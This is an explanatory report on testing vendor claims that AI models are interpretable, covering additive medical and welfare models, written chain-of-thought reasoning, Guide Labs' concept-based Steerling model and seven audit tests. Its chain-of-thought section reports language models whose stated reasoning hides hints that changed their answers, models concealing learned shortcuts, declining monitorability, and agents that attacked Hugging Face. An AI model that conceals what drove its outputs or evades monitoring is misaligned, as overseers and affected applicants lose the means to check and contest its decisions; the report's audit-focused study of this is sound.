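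Chang and colleagues found something similar in data from intensive care. One input was a measure of how well a patient's lungs passed oxygen into the blood. Doctors usually don't measure this in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. In two of the models, the risk of death dropped sharply at exactly 332, so a sick patient who really measured 332 would have looked safer than one who measured slightly more or less. But the dip also made the problem visible. A third model, built from smooth curves, couldn't reproduce the dip and gave distorted risks for patients with nearby values, yet its graph looked more plausible and was harder to check.

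### Too many terms to take in

The pneumonia model has 56 terms, one for each of its 46 inputs and ten for pairs of inputs. Caruana and colleagues would show a doctor all of them, as a scrollable list of graphs. They also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and didn't try to examine all of it. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that added most to the predicted risk.

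For one patient, the model predicted a 93 per cent chance of returning, compared with an average of 9 per cent. The top six terms were all medicines, most of them for cancer or the side effects of its treatment, which suggested aggressive chemotherapy. This is informative, but the six terms account for only about a third of the difference between this patient's score and the average patient's. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction, and say that fewer than 100 are often relevant to a given patient, but that is still too many for a doctor to read on a ward round.

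Explanations for an additive model can also be hard for a computer to produce. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) shows that the difficulty depends largely on the kind of model behind each curve, and sometimes also on the type of input.

### Do readable formulas help people?

Most vendors of readable models assume that people will use a model better if they can see its formula. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants and hypotheses recorded in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw a model with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half saw the formula and half saw only the inputs and the predicted price. Everyone received the same predictions, so any difference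 between the groups came from the presentation.

In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Another 252 estimated prices without a model. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the prediction. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though copying the model's predictions would have given them better estimates on typical apartments.

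The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the price it predicted was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they knew there was a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula once again did worse than those who didn't, but with it there was no significant difference.

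The participants were online workers pricing apartments with one kind of model, and a loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day might do better. Still, a two-input formula is about as readable as a model can be, so the experiments are a good reason not to accept a model's usefulness on sight. They also suggest simple improvements, such as flagging unusual cases and asking staff for their own judgment before showing them the model's.

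The formula did help the researchers themselves find errors. They had time and were looking for a weakness, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights and noticing how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom.

### What doctors saw in the pneumonia model

The pneumonia model is the best-known success of this kind. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a rule-based system trained on similar data had learned the pattern Lipton recalls, that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern and couldn't tell what else the networks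 had learned, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read.

Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again two decades later, as one graph in their additive model. A doctor could delete that term or redraw its graph so that asthma raised the risk. The model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project hadn't noticed. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old system hadn't produced a rule about chest pain. On this dataset, the additive model was also slightly more accurate than the black boxes they compared it with.

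Doctors could spot the asthma error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Other graphs were harder to judge. For example, risk jumped at age 86, and Caruana and colleagues couldn't say whether doctors treated older patients differently or the jump was an artefact. Deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole pattern, since related terms, such as wheezing, could capture part of it.

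Whether the pattern is an error also depends on the model's purpose. In slides from a 2022 talk, Caruana calls the original model correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. It needs repair only if someone will use it to decide on treatment. An examiner can't judge the model's terms without knowing what the buyer will do with the score.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

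Amsterdam built a readable model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The model was an Explainable Boosting Machine with 15 inputs, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. In the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the city said Smart Check made it transparent and explainable which data had led to a flag.

Because the model was readable, the city and outsiders could confirm that its inputs excluded gender, nationality and ethnic background. The designers knew that other inputs might act as proxies for these. But to find out whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often, they needed each applicant's background and the result of an investigation, and neither was in the model.

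The city got this information by having investigators recheck past applications that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, people without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city then gave some past cases more weight and others less, and retrained the model. Most of the difference between nationalities disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

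In mid-2023 the city tried the new version on all incoming applications. The bias had reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The city had wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found something wrong, but the number of investigations rose and the share hardly changed. It shelved the project that November.

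Part of the failure probably came from setting the threshold too low, since more than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, while staff normally flagged about 7 per cent of recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Lighthouse's analysis is limited because privacy law meant the city had to run the tests itself, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

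The model was equally readable before and after the retraining. Someone who studied all 15 curves could not have predicted which groups it would wrongly flag that summer.

### The UK's liver score

Since 2018, the UK has offered most donated livers to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, calculates the score from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Regression models predict how much of the next five years the patient would live through with the liver and without it, and the score is the difference.

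The five-year limit works against younger patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would probably live 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, a gain of two years. A 65-year-old who would live one year without a transplant and 4.5 with one would gain 3.5 years, so the liver goes to the 65-year-old. The formula doesn't count the decades the 30-year-old might have lived beyond those five years.

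People could see this without knowing the weights. A patient group objected to the limit in 2015, according to *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues. But official descriptions of the scheme emphasized the list of inputs, and the limit stayed. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, discovered how the score treated people her age by using a web calculator. The Financial Times reported her case in 2023, and research published the next year confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

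The size of the effect is in dispute. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced.

A different flaw was much harder to find by reading. The score predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without it, so for the first three years patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. Each regression was readable, but the score used one set for patients with cancer and another for everyone else. The mistake appeared only when researchers ran simulated patients through both sets.

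A readable formula is easy to change once someone has found a fault. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the weights in October 2022 and set one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero in May 2023. A committee has since finished reviewing the whole scheme, and the next step is to implement the committee's conclusions, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*.

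## Is a language model interpretable if it shows its reasoning or its concepts?

Unlike the UK's liver score, a language model has billions of weights that nobody can read as a formula, so a vendor who calls one interpretable has to show buyers something else. Some vendors display the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and claim or imply that this is how it reached the answer. Tests show that this reasoning often omits something that changed the answer. Other vendors, such as Guide Labs, build a model whose output passes through named concepts. Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, computes its output partly from the concepts it displays, and partly from concepts that nobody named in advance and a remainder that no concept describes.

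### Why written reasoning can be untrue

Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model puts all the text so far through many layers of arithmetic, and the user sees only the chosen token. The model then uses that token to choose later ones, so writing out the steps can help it get a sum right. But the steps don't have to describe the arithmetic inside the model, and training that rewards right answers does so whatever steps the model writes. The system that checked a firm's grant application could therefore have decided on its answer because of the firm's address before it wrote anything about turnover.

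*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful and a test for each.

| What is wrong | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The model settled on its answer first and wrote a justification afterwards | Add a hint to the question | The answer follows the hint, but the reasoning never mentions it |
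| The model needs the extra rounds of arithmetic, but the words don't describe them | Delete steps or insert mistakes | The answer hardly changes |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning | The model gets more answers wrong |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Results may not carry over between tasks either. When researchers cut short or corrupted the reasoning of earlier Claude models, the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task. A good result on mathematics questions is therefore weak evidence that the model would do well on the same test with grant applications.

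### The hint test

In the first test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers C. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and the model switches to B. If the model argues for B on the merits and never mentions the professor, its stated reasoning leaves out something that probably changed the answer.

Anthropic ran this test in a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so detail is not a sign that reasoning is faithful.

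Young repeated the test on 12 models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Another AI model judged that the reasoning openly depended on the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not clearly better.

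The reasoning openly relied on the hint 79 per cent of the time when the hint came from a stolen answer key, 54 per cent when it was a professor's opinion, and 36 per cent when it was a statement that the model had given the same answer before. The last two kinds of hint are closer to what happens in an office, where a file may contain a manager's view or an earlier refusal.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests the scores may differ because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model itself may have changed. The scoring method alone can change the result substantially. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3 per cent with the AI judge, but 98.9 per cent when a method that first searched for telltale words was applied to the same reasoning. A vendor who advertises a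 faithfulness rate should therefore publish the hints and the scoring rules with it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which reports experiments on three small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. The professor's opinion might have led the model to re-evaluate B, and the argument it then wrote might be what led it to choose B. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning, so a mention doesn't prove the reasoning faithful.

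This is a good reason not to call every such text a fabrication, but the vendor's claim still fails because the text leaves out something that affected the output. An applicant who sees every reason except the decisive one can't contest the decision. The objection is also weaker for Young's results, because the suggested answers were nearly always wrong and a sound argument for them would have been hard to find.

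### When users see only a summary

Developers often show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and they have some good reasons. A competitor could use the full text to train its own model, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But the summary can omit what the reasoning disclosed. If the reasoning mentions a decisive hint 75 per cent of the time, and the summary keeps 80 per cent of those mentions, the user learns about the hint only 60 per cent of the time.

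That example is invented, and Young didn't test summaries. The closest measurement compares the full reasoning with the final answer that a user reads. The table gives percentages for five of the 12 models. The first column of figures comes from the AI judge, and the other two come from a cruder search for words such as "professor".

| Model | Reasoning openly relied on the hint | Reasoning mentioned the hint | Final answer mentioned the hint |
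|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

Across all 12 models, the search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning and 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young thinks the models systematically suppress it, but the gap may partly reflect length, since a short answer leaves out most things. Either way, the model with the most faithful reasoning in the table almost never told the user about the hint, so a vendor could truthfully quote the 89.9 per cent figure for a product whose users see only the answer.

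A summary can also make reasoning look clearer than it was. When OpenAI published examples of its agents' reasoning in a misbehaviour report, it added "plain-language interpretations" beside the originals, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals alone. A buyer who gets only the interpretation can't check it. An outsider who gets only a summary can't tell whether the model or the summary left something out, which is why Davies and Bearman want qualified third parties to have the raw text. The US procurement clause that asks for summarised steps at least warns that the summary isn't a faithful explanation.

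### What developers report about current models

The models Young tested are no longer the leading ones. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed about today's leading models by mid-October 2026.

OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. Monitorability is roughly how much an overseer can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI also said that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. If a model can solve a problem that way, a reader has less reason to think that its written reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written steps produced the answer. In some scenarios, Astra's written reasoning also seemed less faithful than that of an earlier OpenAI model.

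Anthropic's own audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but said it was harder to monitor than the reasoning of its past models. Legible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and Google's safety reports don't systematically cover faithfulness.

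None of the three developers reports tests covering all three rows of the first table. They also measure different things, mostly with private tests that outsiders can't repeat. A hospital choosing between these models therefore can't compare how faithful their reasoning is, and should treat the claim that the reasoning "shows how the model decided" as unproven for all three.

### How Steerling uses concepts

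Guide Labs makes a stronger claim about its design. Its paper *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a component that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and uses that state to score every possible next token. Guide Labs adds a step before the scoring. Each concept has its own list of numbers, and the model gives each concept an activation from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each list by its concept's activation, adds up the results, and uses only this total to score the possible next tokens.

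A concept's contribution to the score of a token is then

activation × (the concept's list · the token's list),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up. Suppose the concept "legal" has an activation of 0.8, and its list matches that of the word "court" with a value of 2.5. It adds 2.0 to the score for "court". Switching the concept off removes exactly 2.0, as long as nothing else changes.

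Even in this design, many concepts had no names because the model learned them by itself. The model Guide Labs released two months later also had a third path. The concept counts in the table come from Guide Labs' announcement of that release, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and the per-token limits come from the later report by Madsen and colleagues.

| Path | What travels through it | Who named it |
|---|---|---|
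| Known concepts | About 33,000 topics, at most 32 of them for any one token | Guide Labs, before training |
| Discovered concepts | About 100,000 patterns that the model found for itself, at most 128 for any one token | Nobody, unless someone studies them afterwards |
| Residual | Whatever the concepts miss | Nobody |

Steerling's residual changes what it means to claim that the model is interpretable. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) sets out the model's main operations in 33 lines of code. The code subtracts the concepts' total from the internal state to get the residual, then adds the total back. Unless someone edits a concept, the final step receives the original internal state.

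The contributions therefore always add up to the output, even when the concepts explain little of it. Similarly, a household budget that lists rent and food and puts everything else under "other" will have the right total, but a reader learns little from it if most of the spending is "other".

### How much the named concepts explain

By Guide Labs' measure, "other" is fairly small. When it released the model, the company reported that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token came from concepts. Madsen and colleagues report 89.3 per cent for a later version trained to follow instructions. This is partly because training randomly removed the residual, which pushed the model to rely on its concepts. Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model, which had only a small effect on its results in several standard tests.

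These results are good evidence that the model relies heavily on its concepts. But about 11 per cent remains outside them, which is a lot for what Guide Labs calls a "small correction term" on its software download page. Even if that remainder has a small average effect on standard tests, it could still decide one person's case.

The 89.3 per cent covers known and discovered concepts together, so the share that comes from concepts named in advance is smaller. A buyer who wants named reasons should ask for that share separately. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of concepts that the company had never trained the model to learn. One distinguishes British from other English spelling, and another responds to broken characters. In software that ranks job applications, a concept for British spelling could act as a proxy for nationality,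 and the recruiter might see only an unlabelled number.

Information can also leak between the paths, as it does through the scores of image models. Madsen and colleagues measure how much the known and discovered concepts overlap, where a lower score is better. The score fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the middle stage of training, then rose to 2.86 after the model learned to follow instructions. They don't know why, but they suspect that concepts are harder to predict in a conversation. If a discovered concept carries some of the same information as "legal", switching "legal" off removes only part of that information.

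The known concepts are also limited because they mostly describe what a passage is about. A list topped by "medical" and "analytical tone" might be accurate for a letter refusing someone treatment, but the patient couldn't learn from it why treatment was refused.

### Who has checked Steerling

Outsiders do not appear to have published an audit of Steerling. Barbiero described the architecture but did not test whether the concepts match their labels, and Guide Labs thanks him for feedback on its report.

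In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), outside researchers used the display to see which concepts shifted as the model's answers to health questions became more overconfident. They gave the model the questions along with examples that encouraged it to recommend action. The largest shifts were mainly in general concepts about procedures and reasoning, not medical ones. This might be a real discovery about the model, or the concepts might be poorly labelled. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers assumed the display was accurate.

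A post on an online forum, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that Guide Labs trained the concepts to match labels, so the model could look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Changing a concept's activation does change the scores, which answers part of the objection. But it is still fair to question whether the concepts mean what their labels say. Guide Labs reports a score of 96.2 per cent for detecting known concepts in new text, which means that if one passage contains a concept and another doesn't, the model ranks them correctly about 96 times in 100. A "sports" concept could score that well and still carry information about gender. Guide Labs has published the model's weights, so outsiders could test this without its permission.

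Madsen and colleagues also mention two smaller designs. Backpack, from 2023, gives each word several lists of numbers that stand for its senses. PRISM, from 2026, builds each prediction from a mixture of prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Neither uses named concepts, so a reader has to work out what each sense means or what the examples in a group have in common. PRISM's prototypes raise the same doubts about grounding as the bird classifiers' prototypes did.

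### What imperfect reasoning is good for

People who defend written reasoning often say that it can reveal bad behaviour even if it leaves things out, and there is evidence for this. The reasoning in Young's experiment openly relied on the stolen answer key in nearly four out of five cases. OpenAI has said that reading its agents' reasoning would probably have exposed their attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, if its monitoring system had been running.

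A model's written reasoning can reveal a problem, but it is weak evidence that there isn't one. If a model writes "refuse, because the surname sounds foreign", a bank should investigate, whether or not that sentence describes how the model reached its decision. If the reasoning doesn't mention the surname, the bank has learned very little about whether the surname mattered. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Anthropic's study also found that models that learned to exploit hints during training mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time, so the text may be least informative about shortcuts that training has rewarded.

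The bank's staff can also use the reasoning to check an answer. If it gives an applicant's income as £32,000 and the payslip shows £23,000, they have found an error, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. But the bank shouldn't copy the reasoning into a refusal notice, because American law requires the notice to state the factors the bank actually considered, and reasoning can help staff catch errors without naming those factors. Steerling's concept contributions wouldn't be enough for the notice either. They can show that "personal finance" raised the score of the word "refused", but the applicant needs to know whether the reason was the income, the debts or the late payment.

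## Which tests separate real transparency from surface structure, and what access do they need?

Seven tests can help an examiner tell whether a display is more than surface structure. Some require only the finished product, while others require the vendor to give access to the model's internals or retrain it. Most vendors give examiners much less access than Guide Labs, which has published Steerling's weights.

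Suppose a vendor sells clinics a tool that analyses a photo of a mole and recommends an urgent referral or routine care. The screen shows six scores from 0 to 1, such as "asymmetry", "irregular border" and "several colours". The vendor calls the tool inherently interpretable and says the recommendation depends only on the six scores.

### Do the scores produce the recommendation?

The rebuilding test shows whether the displayed parts contain enough information to produce the output. The examiner runs a few thousand photos through the tool and records the scores and recommendations. If the vendor has disclosed its formula, the examiner applies it to the scores, and the results should match every recommendation. If not, the examiner uses half of the photos to fit a probe that predicts the recommendations from the scores alone, then tests it on the other half. The test needs only the tool's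 ordinary output, as long as the screen doesn't round the scores.

A mismatch suggests that something else contributes to the recommendation, but it may only mean that the probe is too crude. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines the shortfall by the best possible predictor that uses only the concepts, so any particular probe can make the shortfall look too big. An examiner should try several kinds of probe and keep the one that predicts best.

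Kůr and colleagues also prove a limit on the shortfall that doesn't depend on a probe. Suppose the concepts can reconstruct the network's internal state with a typical error of r, and the final step magnifies any error in that state by at most a factor of L. Then

smallest possible error from the concepts ≤ error of the reconstructed model ≤ L × r.

If r is 0.05 and L is 2, the concepts can reproduce the model's output with a typical error of at most 0.1. A vendor could supply both numbers, but an examiner would need access to the model's internals to check them. The limit applies only to the kind of photos used to measure r, so a limit based on a research hospital's photos may not hold for photos taken with a village clinic's phone camera.

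The rebuilding test doesn't detect leakage inside the scores, which is how the plain bird model nearly passed it. It also can't show that the tool uses the scores, because a separate path could produce the same recommendations.

The correction test shows whether the tool uses the six scores. The examiner raises "irregular border" from 0.2 to 0.9, leaves the other scores alone, and checks whether the recommendation changes as the vendor said it would. A stricter version replaces all six scores at once with those of another patient. If the recommendation depends only on the scores, the tool must give the other patient's recommendation every time, so a single exception disproves the vendor's claim. Both versions need either a product that lets users edit the scores or access to the model's internals.

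A score can pass the correction test without measuring the concept it is named for. Saralajew and colleagues explain why this makes corrections unreliable. The final step of a concept bottleneck model is trained on the model's own scores for concepts such as "curved beak". If those scores actually track the species, the final step learns to use them as evidence about the species. Someone who corrects the score after looking at the beak is then entering a fact about the beak where the model uses information about the species, so the output changes in a way that doesn't reflect the person's judgment. An examiner who gets odd results from sensible corrections should therefore suspect the labels as well as the formula.

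### Do the scores mean what their labels say?

In the swapping test, the examiner replaces the named parts with random or irrelevant ones, refits the final step and measures accuracy again. For the mole tool, this means swapping the six concepts for six random mixtures of the network's internal numbers. If accuracy stays high, as it did when bird classifiers were given pictures of cars, the vendor can't use accuracy as evidence that the concepts are real. This result doesn't show that the original concepts were wrong. The test requires access to the network's internal numbers, so the vendor has to cooperate.

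The removal test checks each label directly. The examiner chooses photos with a high "irregular border" score, blurs the mole's border and records how far the score falls. The drop means little without a control, because blurring any part of the photo might lower the score. The examiner should also blur an area of the same size elsewhere in the photo, and then an area that belongs to a different label.

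The choice of control can change the result considerably. In Saralajew and colleagues' patch-based bird model, blurring the correct body part lowered the score by 0.355 more than blurring a random area did, but by only 0.153 more than blurring an unrelated body part. An examiner who used only the random control would have greatly overestimated how specific the scores were to the correct part. In the embedding model, blurring the correct part lowered the score by 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part.

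Even with controls, the blur itself may affect the result. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one solution. Researchers remove the supposedly important pixels from the images, retrain the model on what is left and measure how much accuracy it loses. Retraining lets the model adjust to the gaps, but an outside examiner can rarely retrain a vendor's model.

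For some labels, the evidence also can't be removed from the photo. Asymmetry is a property of the whole mole, so the examiner would have to edit the mole's shape or find pairs of photos that differ mainly in symmetry. For the other labels, the removal test needs only the ability to submit altered photos and someone qualified to mark where each sign appears.

The planting test shows whether the display would expose a shortcut. The examiner adds a small blue sticker to nine in ten photos of melanomas but only one in ten photos of harmless moles, and the vendor trains a fresh copy of the model on the full set. The copy will probably learn to rely on the stickers. The examiner then shows it harmless moles with stickers. If the copy recommends urgent referral and the screen reads "irregular border: 0.9", the display has failed to expose the shortcut.

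*ICON decomposition* (2026) used the same principle to evaluate a method for auditing ordinary neural networks. The researchers simulated brain images with a known true signal and known misleading factors. They trained 15 networks for each scenario and compared the audit's findings for each network with the truth. Thirteen concepts describing the content of the images accounted for 72 to 84 per cent of the total importance at one layer, but only 1 to 2 per cent two layers later. A network can therefore contain information that hardly affects its output, so finding "irregular border" somewhere inside the mole tool does not show that the recommendation depends on that concept.

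The planting test can't find shortcuts that nobody thought to plant, requires access to the vendor's training process, and is run on a copy instead of the product. An examiner with only the finished tool can add rulers or pen marks to photos of harmless moles and see whether the recommendation changes without a sensible change in the scores. That can catch a shortcut the tool has already learned, if the examiner guesses what it is.

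### Are the reasons stable, and do they help anyone?

In the retraining test, the vendor trains the model several more times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The examiner then compares the versions' explanations for the same patients. As with equally accurate scorecards, each explanation may be faithful to its own version. But if the main reason is the mole's border in one version and its colours in another, a doctor can't conclude from either what makes the mole suspicious.

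Stable reasons can also be wrong, because every version might learn to recognise the same rulers. This test matters most when readers will treat the reasons as facts about the patient, and less when they only need to know what this particular tool did. The vendor can run the test and share the results, so the examiner doesn't need to take the model away.

The reader test is the only one that requires people. Phillips and colleagues describe two ways to measure whether people understand a model. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict how a particular change to the input would affect the output. A nurse who understands the mole tool should be able to say whether it would still recommend urgent referral if the mole's border were smooth.

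The clinic also needs to know whether the display helps staff catch mistakes. The examiner recruits the people who will use the tool and randomly divides them into two groups. Both groups see the photo and the recommendation, but only one sees the six scores. Some of the recommendations are wrong, and the examiner must count how many wrong and how many correct ones each group rejects, because a nurse who rejects everything will catch every error.

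These planted mistakes, or seeded errors, have to resemble the tool's real ones. If the examiner reverses a recommendation but leaves the scores unchanged, the group with the display can catch the error by noticing the mismatch. A real mistake would usually come with scores that support it. The fairest seeded errors are cases the tool actually got wrong, shown with their original scores.

The table maps the seven tests to the four parts of the claim. "Partly" means that a bad result would count against that part, but a good result wouldn't establish it.

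| Test | Readable form | Faithfulness | Grounding | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding: produce the output from the displayed parts | No | Yes | No | No |
| Swapping: use random or irrelevant parts | No | No | Partly | No |
| Removal: take away the evidence a part names | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Correction: change a part and check the output | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Planting: add a known shortcut in training | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
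| Retraining: compare reasons across versions | No | No | No | Partly |
| Reader: predict outputs and find seeded errors | Partly | No | No | Yes |

An examiner can mostly judge readable form by looking at the screen. The other parts together need at least three tests. The two tests marked "yes" for faithfulness work best together because the rebuilding test shows that the scores are sufficient, and the correction test shows that the tool uses them. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) points out that researchers often apply such measures separately, which makes it easy for a vendor to publish only the one that favors its product.

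### A worked acceptance test

The clinic's examiner runs the rebuilding test on 2,000 new photos with known diagnoses. The tool makes the right recommendation for 84 per cent of them. The best probe, which the examiner fitted on other photos, is right for 71 per cent. The table shows how the two results overlap.

| | Scores alone right | Scores alone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 1,380 | 300 |
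| Tool wrong | 40 | 280 |

The gap is 260 photos, or 13 percentage points. Only the 340 photos on which one was right and the other wrong contribute to it, so the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(300 + 40 − (300 − 40)² / 2,000) / 2,000 = 0.017,

or about 1.7 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of that size.

The number of disagreements matters more than the gap in accuracy. Because there are only two possible recommendations, the tool and the probe gave different ones in 340 cases, or 17 per cent. If the 300 and the 40 had both been 170, the gap would have vanished, but the scores would still have led to a different recommendation for one patient in six. An examiner testing faithfulness should therefore report how often the rebuilt output matches the tool's, as well as how often each is correct.

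For the reader test, nurses judge 800 seeded errors, 400 with the display and 400 without. They catch 62 per cent with it and 58 per cent without it. The difference is 4 points, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 400) = 0.068,

or about 7 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 11, so the test doesn't show a benefit. It doesn't show that the display is useless either. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 4-point benefit, the examiner would need about 2,350 judgments in each group.

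Both calculations assume that the observations are independent. No patient can appear twice in the photos, and no batch can share an unusual camera. One nurse's judgment of an error also can't help predict another judgment, which is unlikely to hold if the same nurse makes many of them. Suppose each group had ten nurses who judged 40 errors each, and 5 per cent of the variation in their answers came from differences between nurses. The margin would then grow from 7 points to about 12. Recruiting more nurses would shrink it more than giving the same nurses more photos.

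| Part of the claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Readable form | Six named scores on the screen | Accept |
| Faithfulness | Scores alone are 13 points less accurate and disagree with the tool in 17 per cent of cases | Reject "depends only on the scores", if better probes don't close the gap |
| Grounding | Neither test addresses it | Unproven |
| Usefulness | A 4-point benefit, plus or minus 7 | Not shown |

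The condition in the second row is fair, because every probe might have missed an unusual formula. The vendor can easily settle this by disclosing its formula. If it refuses, the clinic should keep the verdict, since the vendor made the claim and has the evidence. The vendor could also offer a version that actually uses only the six scores, though on these figures it would probably be much less accurate.

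### How much access does an examiner have?

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access by what an investigator can obtain. The last column shows which of the seven tests each level allows.

| Access | What it includes | Who typically has it | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and visible behaviour | An outside regulator | Rebuilding, removal and reader tests, plus correction if users can edit scores |
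| Grey-box | The deployed system's logs, prompts and settings, but not the model's weights or training data | An organisation that uses another company's model | The same, with a better record of what ran |
| White-box | Weights, training data and the training process | The model's owner | All seven |

The vendor thus has the most access and the regulator usually has the least. Definitions of access also vary between papers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes training data and development records as "outside-the-box" access, separate from "white-box" access. A contract promising only "white-box access" could therefore leave out what the planting and retraining tests need, so a buyer should list the items instead of relying on the term.

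An examiner who can only query a model (black-box access) can refute a claim about it more easily than confirm it. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. They also say that this kind of access doesn't let an examiner study a system's components separately. A hidden path around the scores is one such component, so an examiner couldn't isolate it with queries alone.

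*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit because it shows how the system actually behaves, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk for the vendor than handing over the model. The paper also discusses when an auditor needs more access.

This is right about the minimum, because even an examiner who has the weights can't be sure that the live product uses them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with safety and security at leading AI companies, adds that a system's behaviour can change when its developer alters a filter, a prompt or a routing rule, even if the model stays the same. It also found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators in its field had only black-box access and depended on the companies' goodwill to get more.

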